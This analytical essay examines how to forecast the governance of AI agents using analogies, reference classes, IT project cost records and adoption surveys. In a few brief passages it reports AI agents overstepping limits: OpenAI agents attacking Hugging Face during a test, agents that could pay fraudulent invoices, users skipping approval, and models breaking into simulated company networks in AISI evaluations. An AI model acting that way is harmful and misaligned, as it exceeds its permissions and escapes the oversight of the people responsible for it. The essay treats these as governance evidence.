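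The improvement varied by conflict. Structured analogies were right 92% of the time on the dam, compared with 50% for unaided opinion, and 57% of the time on the athletes' dispute, compared with 18%. Across the other six conflicts, the average gain was less than five percentage points. Unaided experts did better on the nurses' dispute, with 73% correct compared with 57%. Only one of the twelve structured forecasts about the telephone bid was correct. Each accuracy figure comes from 8 to 20 forecasts, and eight conflicts is a small sample for predicting how well the method would do on others.

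The most quoted result is that experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right in 60% of their forecasts. That figure comes from only 23 forecasts, fewer than three per conflict, so a few lucky answers could have changed it a lot. Green and Armstrong also defined this group by combining two traits that were each associated with better forecasts in the same data, so a new sample would probably show a smaller advantage. Still, the pattern is sensible. Forecasts from experts who knew two or more analogies were right 56% of the time, against 38% for those who knew only one.

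Knowing particular cases well seemed to matter, but general expertise did not help. Experts with at least five years in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less experience, and working with colleagues made no difference.

The experts were also poor at using their own cases. Green and Armstrong asked them for a personal forecast after they had listed and rated their analogies. In 22 instances that forecast contradicted the analogies. Only 25% of those forecasts were right, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time. This is the best support for using a rule instead of the expert's judgment to make the final forecast, but the choice of rule also matters. Accuracy fell to 39% or 40% when the researchers tried four other ways of combining the cases, though they had chosen their preferred rule before testing it.

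The study's design limits its findings in two ways. The study counted the 44 forecasts from experts who could not think of any analogy as unaided, so the 46% applies only to experts who could think of one. The experts also knew how their own cases had ended when they rated them for similarity, so an expert who already expected the telephone bid to succeed could have unintentionally given a successful takeover a higher rating.

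Another method, simulated interaction, did better on these problems. Volunteers take the parts of the people in a dispute and negotiate until they reach a decision, which becomes the forecast. In the doctoral thesis *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green (2003) reports that student role players, who knew little about the subject, were right 62% of the time, against 45% for experts using structured analogies. Specialists in game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, were right about a third of the time.

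A company deciding how to control an agent could do the equivalent by giving the agent dummy accounts and asking a colleague to play a dishonest supplier. This is much easier than rehearsing a war, and it produces evidence about the agent itself.

### A large class against a few familiar cases

Green and Armstrong's experts supplied analogies from memory. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) asked whether decision-makers do better with a larger set of cases, called a reference class, that includes cases they don't know personally. In a study of private-equity investments, in which funds buy and later sell whole companies, a reference class performed better than a few analogies familiar to the decision-maker.

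In an exercise described in McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters*, a private-equity team forecast the return on one of its current investments by working through the plan step by step. The median forecast was about 50%. The team then compared the investment with categories of similar ones and found that its forecast was more than double the return on the most similar investments. The article calls the estimate based on similar investments more accurate, but the investment was still under way, so the exercise could not show which figure was closer to the final return.

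The second study tested similarity-based forecasting on film revenues. *Deciding How to Decide* (Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke, 2013) explains the principle. Several people rate how similar the new case is to each past case, and a simple statistical procedure turns the ratings into a forecast. In an invented example, three earlier films took $40 million, $100 million and $200 million, and viewers rated their similarity to a new film at 8, 4 and 1. A plain average gives $113 million. Weighting each film by its rating gives (8 × 40 + 4 × 100 + 1 × 200) ÷ 13, or about $71 million. The weighted forecast is lower because the most similar film earned the least.

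Lovallo described the film study in McKinsey's podcast *How to take the ‘outside view’*. Participants saw a poster and a one- or two-line description of a film, and rated its similarity to 40 others chosen by genre, actors and story. The researchers added these ratings to the usual predictors, such as the film's budget and whether it was an action film. The resulting forecasts had an average error of 25%.

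The 2012 paper itself compared similarity-based forecasts with regression models, which predict revenue from measurable features like budget. The similarity-based forecasts were better. Ordinary viewers noticed similarities that the models missed, and these added information even after the researchers accounted for the obvious facts.

The regression comparison is more reliable than Lovallo's comparison with Hollywood practice. Lovallo recalls a studio head saying that the studio's average error was 100%, and he concluded from this that he could cut the error by three quarters. But the studio head's example was a film expected to make $100 million that made $50 million or $150 million, which is an error of 50% of the forecast.

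Film also suits this method, because revenues are on record for thousands of films and most people have some sense of which films are alike. Despite this, the studio head had never used more than two comparisons for a forecast. He also turned down a free trial on his next set of films, telling Lovallo, "I don't want evidence out there that I should've done something different." His refusal had little to do with the quality of the forecasts and more to do with his own position. A security chief who has announced that agents are just the new cloud may have a similar reason to avoid recording how well that comparison predicts.

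### New products and public programmes

A company about to launch a new kind of product has no past sales to extrapolate from, so it often uses the growth curve of an earlier product. The usual tool is the Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969. If F is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought, the share who buy next is (p + qF)(1 − F), where p measures the product's own appeal and q measures the influence of existing owners.

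A review of 213 applications of such models found averages of about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q, which put the peak of annual sales a little over six years after launch. With a p of 0.01 and the same q, the peak comes after more than nine years. A forecaster who copies the figures of one earlier product can therefore misjudge the peak by years, even if the new product follows the same general curve.

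Few studies have directly tested analogy for forecasting sales. Green and Armstrong found one from 1993. A computer program used past promotions to forecast the sales of two products during new promotions, and it did no better than an expert buyer. Two products are too few to settle much, and the buyer was presumably also reasoning from past promotions.

Very new technology is harder to forecast because similar earlier cases may not exist. One answer is to group projects by how new their technology is instead of by what they make. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo cite a RAND Corporation study of 44 chemical plants that were the first to use a new process. The plants cost more than twice their initial estimates to build, and a year after opening, about half were producing less than 75% of what their designers had promised. Managers planning another first-of-its-kind plant could have used those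 figures even if no earlier plant had made the same chemical.

Public programmes are closer to the question of governing agents. Savio and Nikolopoulos (2009), in *Forecasting effectiveness of policy implementation strategies*, argue that analogies suit government schemes that aim to hit a policy target, because uncertainty is high and there is little numerical data. The same could be true of a company's first rules for agents.

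In a 2015 article in the *Journal of Business Research*, Nikolopoulos and several colleagues compared methods for forecasting the impact of unusual events. Structured analogies improved accuracy by 8.4% over unaided judgement. The Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates and revise them after seeing the group's answers, improved it by 27%, and group discussion improved it by 54%. Green and Armstrong had found no benefit from collaboration, so the value of discussion may depend on the problem or on how the group works. In both studies, analogies improved accuracy, but another method improved it more.

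### Conditions behind the better forecasts

The more successful forecasts of roads, private-equity investments and films used many cases, and even Green and Armstrong's experts did better with two analogies than with one. Collecting cases need not take long. In 2004, during the Iraq war, the former special-forces officer Kalev Sepp compiled a list of 53 past counterinsurgencies, with the strategies and outcomes of each, in little more than 36 hours. By comparison, Johnson's advisers had argued for months over Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu. Nobody has scored Sepp's list as a forecast, so it shows only that such a list can be compiled quickly.

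The cases also had known outcomes. According to Green and Armstrong, American environmental officials ignored the need for this when they approved an oil refinery at Eastport in Maine. They relied on one comparison, the port of Milford Haven in Wales, which had a good record but had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the tanker Sea Empress ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil. A company relies on the same sort of evidence if it copies a rival's use of agents because those agents have run for six months without trouble.

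A transport ministry approves many roads, so it can use savings on one to cover overruns on another, and it can check whether its 80% forecasts come true about 80% of the time. A company chooses its first policy on agents only once, so it can't offset a bad result or learn from it in time. But it also makes many smaller decisions, such as what access to give each agent, and it could build up a record of how those turn out.

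Lovallo also advises everyone involved, including the most senior decision-maker, to agree on the cases before anyone sees the resulting forecast, because otherwise people will drop cases that give an unwelcome answer. This is sensible, but the experiments did not isolate its effect. Green and Armstrong's questionnaire asked experts to rate similarity before reporting outcomes, but the experts already knew the outcomes. A stricter test would have one group rate similarity from case descriptions that omit the outcomes, without knowing which forecast their ratings supported.

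Courtney and colleagues recommend reasoning from cases especially when managers don't know what causes success. McDonald's, for example, can use ordinary financial models to choose a site for a new American restaurant because it knows which factors make a site profitable. It has no such model for responding to public anger about obesity, so they suggest looking at how the tobacco, gambling, firearms, soft drinks and baking industries dealt with similar hostility.

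That advice fits the causal test's exception for strong patterns across many cases, although it seems to conflict with the test itself. The British road planners did not need to know why each earlier road had overrun. A security chief who relies only on the cloud precedent has no such pattern, and would need either to explain why the cloud controls worked or to find enough other technologies to show a pattern.

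## Whether cloud, mobile and enterprise software form a usable reference class

A forecaster who uses cloud computing, smartphones and enterprise software as a reference class for AI agents needs a reason for choosing these three cases and not others. The argument for the comparison is that companies brought all three under control with much the same methods, so those methods will probably work for agents too. Without a reason for the selection, a forecaster can't rely on the apparent base rate of three successes out of three.

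### The narrowest class with adequate statistics

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's classic advice for finding the probability of an event is to use the narrowest class that contains it and has adequate statistics. *Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 2013) illustrates this with a baseball fan who wants to know the chance that the New York Mets will win their next game, at home with Dwight Gooden pitching and Keith Hernandez batting. The fan has records of all home games and of the home games Gooden pitched, but none that involve Hernandez. Reichenbach's advice is to use Gooden's home games and ignore Hernandez.

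A narrower class contains cases more like the one at hand, but fewer of them. A class that matched the next game in every respect would contain only that game. The advice also fails when two classes overlap and neither contains the other.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, show this with a puzzle about a rodeo. Only 10 of the 1,000 people there paid to get in. The crowd includes 10 Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only person who is both. The chance that Alfred sneaked in is 99% judging by the whole crowd, 10% judging by the Scouts and 33% judging by the Canadians. Reichenbach would discard the crowd as too wide, but has no way to choose between Scouts and Canadians. (The totals in this version happen to clear Alfred. Had Alfred not paid, 9 other Scouts and 2 other Canadians would have, which makes 11. A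 detail of the case settles what the choice of class could not.)

The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the problem affects both frequency definitions of probability and rival definitions, such as those based on physical tendencies or rational belief. Some versions avoid it, but only by giving too little guidance to be useful. Hájek thinks philosophers can solve the conceptual half of the problem by treating every probability as conditional, so that Alfred has one probability given that he is a Scout and another given that he is Canadian. Anyone who has to act on a single figure must still choose a condition.

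Doctors also choose a reference class when they estimate a patient's risk. The actor Angelina Jolie's doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably because they had placed her among women with a particular genetic mutation. Höltgen (2026) points out in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that other doctors might have used other categories.

### Agents as members of several classes

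An AI agent belongs at least as clearly to four classes:

| Class | Past members | What they suggest about agents |
|---|---|---|
| Business software | Payroll packages, cloud storage | Access rules and inventories will work after some years of catching up |
| General-purpose technologies, which change many industries | Electricity, the internet | Large gains will take decades because organisations have to reorganise |
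| Automated decision systems | Trading programs, hospital risk scores | Some will pass their tests and then fail in use, perhaps too fast for anyone to step in |
| New kinds of worker | Agency staff, outsourced call centres | They will need supervision and narrow duties as well as limited access |

None of these classes contains all the others. The narrowest class that fits all four descriptions is their overlap, and it contains almost nothing but agents, so agents are in the same position as Alfred.

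The reference classes conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly bear on different questions. Electricity is evidence about the pace of change, and trading programs are evidence about what can go wrong. The classes conflict mainly over controls: a correct list of permissions may be enough if an agent is like a payroll package, but an agent that is like a temporary worker may misuse access it legitimately has.

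The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treats competing reference classes as a warning that none of them may give a good forecast. *The Outside View's Domain* (Yudkowsky, 2008) presents an imaginary dialogue in which Plato argues that souls survive death because life and death alternate as waking and sleep do. Plato dismisses each objection as the kind of excuse a software manager makes for expecting a project to finish on time. His opponent asks why life is not more like a candle, which burns out and does not relight. Neither can prove the other's comparison wrong. The opponent says that if they argued about what happens inside a living body, they would at least be making testable claims.

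Plato reasonably replies that people who reason about inner workings may merely agree on something foolish. Being testable in principle does not make reasoning about causes reliable. With agents, however, tests are often easy to run, since a company can try an agent on dummy accounts.

### Three successes out of three

Suppose, generously, that the same playbook of listing every system, giving each an owner and limiting access succeeded with enterprise software, smartphones and cloud computing. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule estimates the chance of another success after s successes in n tries as (s + 1)/(n + 2). Three successes in three tries give 4/5.

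The rule assumes a uniform prior, meaning that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After three successes, the probability that the true rate lies below some value r is r⁴. The middle 95% of the distribution therefore runs from about 0.40 (the fourth root of 0.025) to 0.99 (the fourth root of 0.975). Three successes out of three are thus compatible with a playbook that fails more often than it works. Raising the bottom of that range to 0.9 would take 35 straight successes.

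The estimate also depends heavily on the list. A critic could add three technologies for which the usual controls failed or came very late:

- **Email**, through which attackers still trick staff into giving away passwords.
- **Office macros**, small programs inside documents, which spread viruses from 1995. Microsoft began blocking those in files from the internet by default only in 2022.
- **Internet-connected cameras**, which attackers took over in huge numbers in 2016 because many still had their factory passwords.

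With three successes and three failures, Laplace's rule gives a 4/8, or 1/2, chance of success, with a 95% range of about 0.18 to 0.82. Scoring the same cases differently can also change the estimate. If cloud counts as a failure because many companies still have trouble listing what they have in it, the original three waves give 3/5 instead of 4/5.

All these figures depend on the assumption that the waves are interchangeable, so that each had the same underlying chance of success and agents have it too. They can't be used to refute someone who thinks agents are a different kind of thing, because that person rejects the assumption.

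### Remembered waves and shared suppliers

People usually list past technology waves from memory, and they remember the technologies that lasted. In the 2000s nearly every office computer ran Adobe Flash, which played animations and small applications inside web pages. Attackers repeatedly exploited its flaws, and Adobe withdrew it at the end of 2020. Few people would now call Flash a technology wave, so the list omits a case in which companies dropped a technology instead of bringing it under control.

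This kind of loss can be large in company records. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth* (Theising, Wied and Ziggel, 2022) covers 21,808 American firms between 1950 and 2019. The survival rate was 97% over one year but only 48% over ten. An analyst who calculated typical ten-year growth from these records would be describing only the surviving firms.

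Choosing only technologies that lasted distorts forecasts of adoption most directly. A list of enterprise software, smartphones and cloud computing omits the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, which many companies bought and later abandoned. A forecast about controls should count an abandoned technology as a failure if companies could not make it safe, but one they dropped because it was not useful has little bearing on whether controls work.

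The three waves also overlapped. Microsoft sells business software, runs one of the largest clouds and supplies tools for managing employees' phones, and many customers control access to all of them through one Microsoft directory of staff accounts. SAP, whose packages defined the enterprise software wave, now sells them as cloud services. Progress with one technology therefore helped with the others, so the three successes are not independent evidence. In the extreme case where they count as one success, Laplace's rule gives 2/3, with a range of 0.16 to 0.99.

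The overlap also gives optimists a better argument than the count of successes. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also sell agents and can extend their existing account systems to cover them, which is a causal reason to expect some controls to carry over. A customer can check this for each supplier. The argument does not apply to an agent that an employee builds at home.

### Thousands of projects

The arrival of AI agents is a single event, but companies will run thousands of projects to install them and have already run thousands of other IT projects.

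Roth and Tolbert show that the reference class problem is easier to resolve when there are many cases to predict. Suppose a hospital has two statistical models that predict which patients will return within 12 weeks, and the models disagree about many patients. The hospital can treat those patients as a reference class, follow them to see which model was closer, and use their outcomes to correct at least one model. Two models therefore can't both fit the evidence and keep disagreeing about a large share of patients. The choice of reference class remains a problem for any single patient, as it does for a single technology wave.

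With enough cases, researchers can also test whether a reference class is well chosen, but three waves are too few. For each firm, Theising and colleagues collected past firms that resembled it in one respect, such as profit margin, and used the spread of those firms' later sales growth as a forecast. If the classes are good, a tenth of firms should end up in the lowest tenth of their forecasts, another tenth in the next, and so on. Past profit margins proved a particularly good basis for choosing similar firms.

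The record of IT projects is much less reassuring than the usual story of past technology waves. The clothing company Levi Strauss planned a $5 million computer project and in 2008 took a $192.5 million charge against its earnings because of it. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011) studied 1,471 IT projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%. But one project in six was what they call a "black swan", with an average cost overrun of 200% and a schedule overrun of almost 70%.

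*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) uses a later dataset of 5,392 projects that companies and American government agencies completed between 2002 and 2014. The dataset has estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The figures below are actual cost divided by estimated cost, so 1.0 means a project cost what its planners expected.

| Type of project | Number | Median | Mean | Largest |
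|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise resource planning | 1,612 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 79.8 |
| Human resources | 459 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 38.0 |
| Management information | 216 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 80.0 |
| Supply chain | 684 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 280.4 |
| All projects, including other types | 4,677 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 280.4 |

The typical project came in on budget, and overruns were about as common as underruns. A few very large overruns raised the mean. The worst was a job to customise a workflow, which had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000.

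Project costs above twice the estimate follow a power law, which makes extreme values far more common than under a bell curve. Among projects that cost more than double the estimate, the share that cost more than x times the estimate is roughly (x/2)^(−1.3). About 41% of them therefore cost more than four times the estimate, and 12% more than ten times. Actual overruns beyond ten times were even worse than this curve implies.

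With a distribution like this, the average is a poor planning figure because it depends on how many extreme overruns the sample happens to include. That may partly explain why the mean overrun was 27% in the 2011 sample and 80% in the later one. The researchers calculate that the largest expected overrun rises with the number of projects to the power 0.77, so doubling the number of projects raises it by about 70%.

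The choice of reference class affects the average overrun a planner should expect more than it affects the worst cases, which can ruin a company. A planner who treats an agent as enterprise software would expect a mean overrun of 30%, while one who uses all IT projects would expect 80%. But the extreme tails did not differ significantly between project types.

### What project records predict about agents

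Installing agents across a company's finance, email and customer systems is an IT project, so these figures are a reasonable starting point for estimating its cost and delay. If the 2011 odds hold and the projects are independent, a company that starts six has about a two-in-three chance of at least one black swan. An average black swan with a $1 million budget would cost $3 million.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that extreme overruns arise when a problem in one component spreads to others that depend on it. They simulated systems of 300 components, gave one a random overrun and let it spread along the connections. Over 5,000 runs, the total costs followed a power law much like the one seen in real projects. The simulation shows that this mechanism could produce the pattern, but nobody has traced it in actual projects. If the explanation is right, an agent connected to a dozen systems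 is much more exposed to such overruns than one that only drafts text in a separate window.

*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) compared IT with 22 other types of project and found IT's cost risk uniquely high, mainly because of extreme cases. It suggests that custom-built systems and hasty decisions are to blame, and recommends standard modules and slower decisions. The data do not prove this explanation, but it is a reason to start with a standard agent connected to one or two systems.

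If managers object that no earlier project involved an agent, research on more than 1,300 IT projects gives some reason to distrust the objection. *The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) reports no correlation between how unique projects were and how unique their managers thought they were, but a strong link between perceived uniqueness and poor performance. The link may run both ways, since a manager whose project is in trouble has a motive to call it exceptional. *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) attributes poor results to the habit of treating projects as one of a kind. An agent can raise new security problems even if the project to install it runs late for the same reasons as earlier IT projects.

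The 2022 sample probably makes IT projects look better than they are. Only 29 of the 367 firms approached supplied data, all of them kept formal project records, and the sample leaves out cancelled projects. The figures also exclude running costs after installation. This omission matters for agents because suppliers often charge for each use of the underlying model, so heavy use can be expensive.

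The records contain nothing about harm from an agent's actions. An agent that a company installs on time and within budget can still pay a fraudulent invoice. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and no measure of cost against budget would have shown the attack. Calculating a base rate for harm would require both the number of incidents and the number of agents in use. News reports cover some incidents, but few organisations know how many agents they run, and fewer publish the number.

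### The dispute over "the outside view"

A forecast based on thousands of project costs and one based on three remembered technology waves can both be called "the outside view". Kokotajlo argues in *Taboo "Outside View"* that the phrase now covers too much, because people also use it for things such as extending a trend, deferring to experts and discounting a claim that sounds strange. Kokotajlo guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class.

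Kokotajlo also objects to the popular practice of making an "inside" and an "outside" estimate and averaging them by intuition, which research on forecasting tournaments does not support. Kokotajlo would drop both phrases and have people name the method they are using. Readers are more likely to ask why the cloud is the right case if a forecaster writes "I am reasoning by analogy from the cloud" than if the forecaster writes "on the outside view."

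Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, replied that people usually make clear which trend or group of experts they mean. He preferred a smaller change, from "the outside view" to "an outside view", because there is always more than one. He also argued that people are often bad at causal reasoning about complicated social questions, so even a loose comparison may be better than the reasoning it replaces.

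His example was the claim that AI had reached the intelligence of an insect just as computers matched an insect's brain in computing power, so human-level AI would follow once computers matched ours. Garfinkel noted that Hans Moravec and Nick Bostrom had described much older systems as roughly insect-like in the 1990s, which was a reason to distrust the impression that AI had only just reached that level. Another commenter thought Bostrom's remark was little more than a quip. AI has since advanced fast enough to suggest that people who expected rapid progress were closer to the truth, even if the insect argument was weak.

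Later reviewers of Kokotajlo's post were also divided. One argued that people misuse many good terms, and that "taboo the outside view" had itself become a slogan that made conversations worse. Another still found "inside view" and "outside view" useful for distinguishing reasoning based on mechanisms from reasoning based on patterns. Kokotajlo stood by the stronger advice but accepted that the milder version, asking people what they mean, was sensible.

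Yudkowsky offered a more exact test in a comment on the post. If a new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is drawing an analogy, not using a reference class. He argued that in the successful studies, the new case was the same kind of thing as the old ones, as with this year's Christmas shopping and that of past years.

Whether agents pass the test depends on what is being forecast. Management brought in enterprise software and staff often brought in smartphones, so the earlier waves differ widely in how they entered organisations, and agents fall within that range. A forecast about who will bring agents in can therefore treat the waves as a reference class, though a very small one. But agents can choose many of their own actions, which makes them differ more from the earlier waves than those waves differ from one another, so a forecast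 about controls is an analogy and needs a causal argument for each control.

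## Whether agents are spreading and changing at the pace of earlier technologies

Claims about speed are easier to check than claims about controls, because statisticians have counted the users of earlier technologies for decades. But "adoption" can mean that people have tried a technology, that a firm uses it somewhere, or that a firm depends on it. Comparisons of AI with past waves often go wrong by using one of these measures for AI and another for the older technology.

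### People who have tried it

In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024 and found that 39% used generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. This was less than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their figures for older technologies, reported by Delcid, Gao and Jeon (2024), show that about 20% of Americans used the internet two years after its launch, and the same share used personal computers after three.

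Bick and colleagues found that generative AI had spread through workplaces about as fast as the PC, and faster only when they counted use at home. Price probably explains much of that lead. An IBM PC cost more than $1,500 in 1981 without a monitor, while ChatGPT has a free version that people can use on a phone they already own.

The share of Americans using generative AI has grown faster than smartphone ownership did. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts the share using generative AI at 62% in May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. Pew Research Center found that 35% of American adults owned a smartphone in May 2011, nearly four years after the first iPhone, and 77% in late 2016.

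But Pew counted smartphone owners, most of whom carry their phones all day. Only a quarter of generative AI users said they used it daily, or roughly 15% of the population. Daily use of AI in 2026 was probably less common than daily use of smartphones in 2011.

A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Netflix, Facebook and others. Narayanan and Kapoor object in *AI as Normal Technology* that social networks grow slowly at first because they are useless without other members, and that Netflix required a subscription. They add that ChatGPT apparently took another year to go from 100 million to 200 million users. Growth later sped up, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, though a weekly user may ask only one question a week.

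### Firms that use it at all

Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, offers the fairest comparison for firms because it has surveyed the same population, firms with at least ten employees, about all three technologies.

| Technology | Rough starting point | Share of EU firms using it |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise resource planning, the core of enterprise software | SAP's R/3, 1992 | 43% in 2023 |
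| Cloud services | Amazon's first cloud services, 2006 | 19% in 2014, 45% in 2023 |
| AI of any kind | ChatGPT, 2022 | 8% in 2023, 20% in 2025 |

Cloud services took eight years to reach about a fifth of these firms, while AI reached that share three years after ChatGPT's release. AI then gained about six percentage points a year, twice the cloud's average. Counting from ChatGPT's release makes AI's spread look somewhat faster than it was, since about 8% of firms already used older kinds of AI in 2021. Even so, the figures support *AI Adoption* (chuvakin, 2025), a post on Google Cloud's security forum that claimed, without giving any data, that AI is spreading much faster than the cloud did.

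Measured AI use among American businesses depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau stopped asking about AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about its use in any business function. The measured rate jumped to about 18%, although firms' actual use had presumably changed very little.

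Under the new wording, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows the rate rising from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. This was slightly more than firms had expected. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December and May, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months.

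The Census Bureau's figures on AI use may soon stop being comparable with earlier ones again. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, noted that since 19 October 2026 the Bureau has asked firms about "Super Intelligence or SI", following an executive order. A business owner who reported using AI in July might hesitate to answer yes to that question.

Other measures of business use are much higher:

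- **56%** of the American businesses whose spending the payments company Ramp can see bought an AI product in September 2026. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as more than half of "all businesses", but Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, points out that the sample consists of businesses in Ramp's own transaction data.
- **69%** of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia actively use AI, according to a survey of nearly 6,000 executives by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*.
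- **Nearly 90%** of respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function. More than a third of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, yet 78% of the labour force worked at a firm that had. Most of the gap comes from firm size. Firms with fewer than five employees make up 57% of all firms, while those with 250 or more make up under 1% but employ 56% of workers. The lower adoption figure is more useful to a policymaker worried about small shops, while a security chief at a large company can assume that most comparable companies already have AI somewhere.

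### Firms that depend on it

A company that installs an enterprise resource planning system keeps its accounts and orders there, so using the system nearly always means depending on it. Companies often depended less on the cloud. In 2014 about two thirds of the European firms that bought cloud services used them for email. Many firms had therefore adopted the cloud without moving anything a security team would have considered a core system.

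AI use in most firms still looks shallow. Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over three years. In Census data from the winter of 2025–26 reported by Tabarrok, 95.7% of American businesses likewise said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. Allen cites survey results showing that 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025 but only 12% used it every day.

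These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that organisations will change slowly. They argue in AI as Normal Technology that high user numbers don't show deep use, and give two examples. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Most American doctors reported using AI in 2024, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

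The same essay contains a reason for caution about the first example. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which automatically chooses when to think at length, and use of thinking models rose sharply without anyone having to retrain or reorganise. An awkward menu had held back use for a year, and OpenAI removed it. Suppliers could similarly deepen the use of agents by switching them on inside products that firms already rely on. They could not as easily redesign a hospital's diagnostic procedures, and the slow growth in diagnosis probably has other causes.

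The argument that "wide is not deep" could be used to explain away any figure, so it needs a result that would count against it. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, a modest gain that fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If the same executives reported gains several times larger in 2029, that would seriously weaken the theory of slow diffusion.

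The executives and the Census Bureau's respondents answered before most of 2026's models existed. Employment is also a poor measure of dependence, since a firm can come to rely on AI to write its software while keeping the same number of programmers. So the surveys show that AI had not transformed most firms by early 2026, but they can't show how many would struggle if it stopped working.

### What is known about agents

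None of these figures counts agents. Until October, the Census question listed "virtual agents" as one example of AI, so a firm with a simple customer-service chatbot could truthfully answer yes. Most of the available figures on agents in regular use come from companies that sell AI tools or advice about them.

Estimates of agent adoption vary with the people surveyed. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 23% of respondents said their organisation was scaling up an agent system somewhere in the business, and another 39% said it was experimenting with agents. No more than 10% were scaling agents in any one function, such as finance or marketing. Late in 2025 LangChain, whose software developers use to build agents, surveyed about 1,300 people and found that 57% had agents in live use. Most of its respondents build agents for a living, so the figure is weak evidence of how many ordinary firms use them.

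Records of what agents do are better evidence than opinions about them. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed how long its coding agent worked after each instruction before stopping. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. New users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%.

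The study covers one supplier's product, mostly used by programmers, and the supplier has an interest in showing that people trust it. Still, its findings are useful for governing agents and are missing from the adoption surveys. Most use was brief, but the small share of long unattended runs, where a mistake can go furthest before anyone notices, was growing quickly. More experienced users also skipped approval more often, so a company's supervision of its agents may weaken as its staff get better at using them.

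### How long rules took for the cloud

NIST started drafting its definition of cloud computing in 2009, three years after Amazon launched its first cloud services, and published the final version in September 2011, after 15 drafts. In December 2011 the White House told agencies to use FedRAMP, the American government's new programme for approving cloud services. FedRAMP began operating in June 2012 and granted its first approval that December. An international standard for cloud security controls, ISO/IEC 27017, did not appear until 2015. Suppliers often needed a year or more to get a service through FedRAMP, and in March 2025 the agency that runs it announced an overhaul to automate much of the checking.

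AI suppliers release major models far more often than that. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra between the spring and mid-November of 2026, roughly one every two to three months. NIST began work on agent standards in February 2026. If that work takes as long as defining cloud computing did, a little over two years, OpenAI alone could release about ten more models before the standards are final.

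Counting releases exaggerates the problem, however. The cloud also changed constantly while officials were writing rules for it. Amazon announced 82 significant new services and features in 2011 and more than 1,000 in 2016, yet NIST has never had to replace its definition of cloud computing. The new products didn't change the features it describes, such as self-service. A rule goes out of date when a release makes one of its assumptions false, and most releases of most technologies don't do that.

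### Test networks that models outgrew

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, provides the clearest evidence that some AI releases do overturn assumptions. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and measures how far a model can break into them without human help.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that a second model, GPT-5.5, also finished within weeks of Mythos Preview.

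The Institute warned at the time that the network was small and weakly defended, so success there did not show that a model could attack a well-protected company. It then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted weaknesses.

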